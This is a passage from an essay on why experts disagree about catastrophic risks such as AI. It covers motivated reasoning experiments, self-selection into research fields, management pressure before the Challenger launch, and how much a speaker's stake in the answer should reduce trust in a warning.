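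Suppose the public draws made it clear that this compartment was mostly white. A student who had drawn a green ball should now give Group 1 a probability of 75%, and one who had drawn a red ball should give it 25%. They have gone from complete agreement to a gap of 50 percentage points by watching the same draws and interpreting them the same way. The students' bets diverged much as the theory predicts. In the other half of the games, the public draws came from both compartments, and the disagreement shrank.

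At the end of each game, the students learned how many bets everyone had placed on each group, then bet once more. Since the bets reflected the private draws, this was enough information for perfect reasoners to agree. But students still disagreed in 9 of the 24 games. On average, they gave their own earlier bets more than twice the weight of other people's. Yet most of the earlier bets had been on the right group in 21 of the 24 games.

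The students had money at stake, so they were not lying. They had no reason to want either answer, and the experimenters had given them the same prior about the urns. That leaves distrust of other people's reasoning as the explanation. Some distrust was reasonable, because about a fifth of the students had clearly favoured one group after the first draw, when they had no information about which was right. But these students trusted others least, giving their own bets more than ten times as much weight as other people's. The rest gave their own bets about 50% more weight, which could be due to chance.

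Only about ten of the 48 students, a fifth of the sample, caused most of the trouble, but the contrast with the public draws is still useful. Students accepted evidence they saw directly but discounted it when they had to infer it from someone else's choices. Two experts on extinction who exchange estimates must each infer the other's evidence in the same way, so they would probably do better to exchange the evidence itself.

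#### Messages that should teach nothing

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) set out to isolate motivated reasoning. Earlier experiments had given people partly informative news and checked whether they learned more from good news than from bad. By Thaler's count, three such studies found this difference and five did not. People tend to react too little to any news, which can hide a smaller effect of motive.

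His solution was to send people messages from which an unbiased person would learn nothing. About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions on subjects such as crime, immigration and climate change. One question gave the rate of murder and manslaughter in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked for the rate in 2016. The experiment then had three steps:

1. The participant gave a guess that she thought was equally likely to be too high or too low.
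2. She received a message that the true answer was higher than her guess, or that it was lower. A source called True News, which was always right, or one called Fake News, which was always wrong, had sent it. She didn't know which.
3. She estimated the probability that the message came from True News.

Suppose the message is "higher". She thinks there is a 50% chance that the answer is higher than her guess, so to her there is a 50% chance that True News would send this message. There is also a 50% chance that Fake News would send it, because Fake News says "higher" when the answer is lower. The Bayes factor is therefore 1, and she should trust the message exactly as much as she would have trusted the opposite one. Her prior about crime doesn't matter because the message compares the answer with her own guess, so a Republican who guesses high and a Democrat who guesses low should both learn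 nothing about the source.

Thaler describes a motivated reasoner as someone who acts as if she had received an extra piece of evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor × motive factor

The motive factor is above 1 when the conclusion is welcome and below 1 when it isn't. Since the Bayes factor here is 1, any difference in trust between welcome and unwelcome messages comes from the motive factor.

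Participants thought that messages favouring their own party were 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages against it, with a standard error of 0.6 points. The effect was clear on eight of the nine political topics and larger among stronger partisans. Trust in messages on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the country, fell in between. Participants also trusted favourable messages about their own performance in the experiment more. Thaler repeated the study a year later with new participants and got the same main results. Accurate answers improved participants' chances of a bonus, so they had a reason to say what they believed.

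Even a difference of 9 points could add up. If trust was centred on 50%, the average answers were 54.5% and 45.5%, whose odds differ by a factor of about 1.4. Suppose two people with opposite motives read the same reports about a risk, and each report pushed their odds apart by that factor. After 15 reports their odds would differ by a factor of over 200, about as much as the two groups' in the 2023 project. The experiment doesn't show that the bias accumulates in this way, but people were more likely to revise their guesses away from the average guess than towards it, even though the messages contained no information.

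The experiment tested ordinary partisans recruited online, and experts might do better or worse. *Sorting Fact from Fiction* (2026), a paper on people's ability to judge news, found that people with higher cognitive ability were generally better at telling true claims from false ones, even when the truth went against their own positions. On some topics, however, higher ability went with more motivated reasoning. Complex topics also produced more motivated reasoning than simple ones, and estimating the chance of extinction is very complex.

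Another limit, which matters more for experts on catastrophe, is that the test can detect a motive only if the researcher knows which answer each person would welcome. Thaler could assume that Republicans would like to hear that crime rose under Obama, but what an expert on AI risk would like to hear is much less clear. High estimates make her work seem important, but she would also have to live with the danger. The design also needs questions with known answers, so it can't test beliefs about 2100 directly. It could test the same experts on related facts, such as how often laboratories have accidentally released a virus.

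### How honest people form lopsided groups

Groups of experts can lean heavily to one side even if none of them has a motive to believe anything. People who think a risk is high are more likely to spend their careers on it. Suppose that among 1,000 young scientists, 800 put some risk at 1% and 200 put it at 20%. If 2% of the first group and 20% of the second go to work on the risk, the new field will have 16 people who put it at 1% and 40 who put it at 20%. The median estimate will be 20% in the field, compared with 1% among all 1,000 scientists, without anyone having changed their mind.

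Funding and recommendations can sort researchers further by their risk estimates, even if everyone involved acts in good faith. A foundation looking for good researchers will ask people it already trusts, who will tend to recommend people whose arguments they find convincing. If it supports half of the 40 researchers who put the risk at 20% and a quarter of the 16 who don't, 20 of its 24 researchers will hold the 20% estimate.

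Self-selection can also make a group more optimistic. People who think a technology is dangerous are less likely to take a job building it, so the engineers who know most about how it works may be unusually unconcerned about its risks. A survey of either group will therefore reflect who chose to join as well as what members have learned.

For an outsider, a lopsided group is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty, but its consensus is also weaker evidence for the 20% estimate than it seems. If the 40 already believed in the 20% before they studied the subject, their agreement isn't the result of 40 investigations. It would be stronger evidence if many had started at 1% and moved to 20% because of what they found. Even then, it would help to know whether they could have predicted the change when they took the job, since new members of any profession tend to pick up its opinions.

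### Pressure on the Challenger engineers

In some disputes there is direct evidence that pressure affected what people said. Price retells a National Public Radio report about the night before the Space Shuttle Challenger exploded. Five engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the shuttle's boosters, argued for hours that it was too dangerous to launch because the forecast was below freezing. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned managers in a memo six months earlier that the seals could cause a catastrophe and kill people.

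Thiokol's managers agreed with the engineers at first and formally recommended a delay. NASA officials on the conference call objected. One said he was "appalled", and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. The managers then decided to "put their management hats on", overruled the engineers and told NASA to launch.

The company reversed its recommendation in one evening after an important customer expressed displeasure, and Price's account mentions no new facts about the seals in between. This reversal is much stronger evidence of motivated belief than the gap between the engineers' estimates and management's. The story also includes what the engineers said in private, months before anyone had a reason to misrepresent what they had believed.

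The record shows that interest influenced the decision, but it doesn't settle what each manager believed when he gave the new recommendation. The managers may have recommended a launch that they still thought too dangerous, or NASA's anger may have persuaded them that the engineers were exaggerating. In the table's terms, the first would be lying and the second motivated reasoning.

### Accusations of motive in the dispute over AI

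Accusations about AI risk usually rest on much less. In 2023, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to the harms AI was already causing. According to Price, who wrote a reply, the editorial called talk of existential risk "a magician's sleight of hand" that distracts from the real issues. It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine benefits technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them. A week later, a similar article in the *Washington Post* quoted critics who thought claims about existential risk sounded more like religion than research.

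The editorial's evidence is that somebody benefits. That may give companies a reason to exaggerate, but many of those raising the alarm are academics. Price names Stuart Russell of Berkeley, one of the field's leading scientists. Companies also may not gain by saying their product might kill everyone, since that is a strong argument for regulating them.

Price is also harsh, calling such dismissiveness "little short of reckless", but he mostly criticises the editors' reasoning. He thinks they could not have had the expertise to rule out a danger that leading scientists take seriously. His most charitable explanation is that they overlooked the principle that worse disasters deserve attention at lower probabilities. He warns that people often attack the character of those who bring bad news, because the news is unwelcome or because a safety team competes with them for money and attention.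 The second reason could apply to people who work on AI's present harms and want more resources for them, but Price doesn't claim that it explains the editorial and offers no evidence that it does.

His principle may also explain why some warnings sound insincere. Someone who puts a risk at 1% may campaign as hard as someone who puts it at 20%, because a 1% chance of everyone dying is already intolerable. An opponent who judges her belief by the strength of her language will think she is exaggerating. Stating her estimate along with her demand would clear up the misunderstanding.

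#### How much an interest should count

A stake in the answer makes a person's statement less informative, and we can calculate by how much. Suppose a disinterested expert would call a technology dangerous in 80% of the cases where it is dangerous and 20% of the cases where it isn't. Her warning has a Bayes factor of 4, and would raise a listener's estimate of the danger from 10% to 31%. An expert who profits from alarm might give the same warning in 90% of the cases where it is true and 70% where it is false. His warning has a Bayes factor of about 1.3, and would raise the listener's estimate from 10% to only 12.5%.

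So the listener should pay less attention to the interested expert, but she shouldn't treat his warning as evidence of safety unless she thinks he was more likely to give it when it was false than when it was true. His interest doesn't show that he is insincere, since he may have taken the job because he already believed in the danger. It also has no bearing on a measurement or an argument that she can check for herself. Price similarly says that institutions should try to filter out attacks on a whistleblower's character unless they affect the credibility of the advice.

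People on both sides of the AI dispute have something to gain. Companies that sell AI benefit if customers think it is safe, researchers who study its dangers need funders to take those dangers seriously, and critics of present harms want attention for their own cause. An outsider who ignored everyone with an interest would have few experts left. To show that a particular group is lying about AI, an accuser would need something like Boisjoly's memo, such as a private forecast that contradicts a public one. To show that the group is sincere but biased, the accuser would need a record of its estimates on many questions, and those estimates would have to drift towards the answers the group would like.
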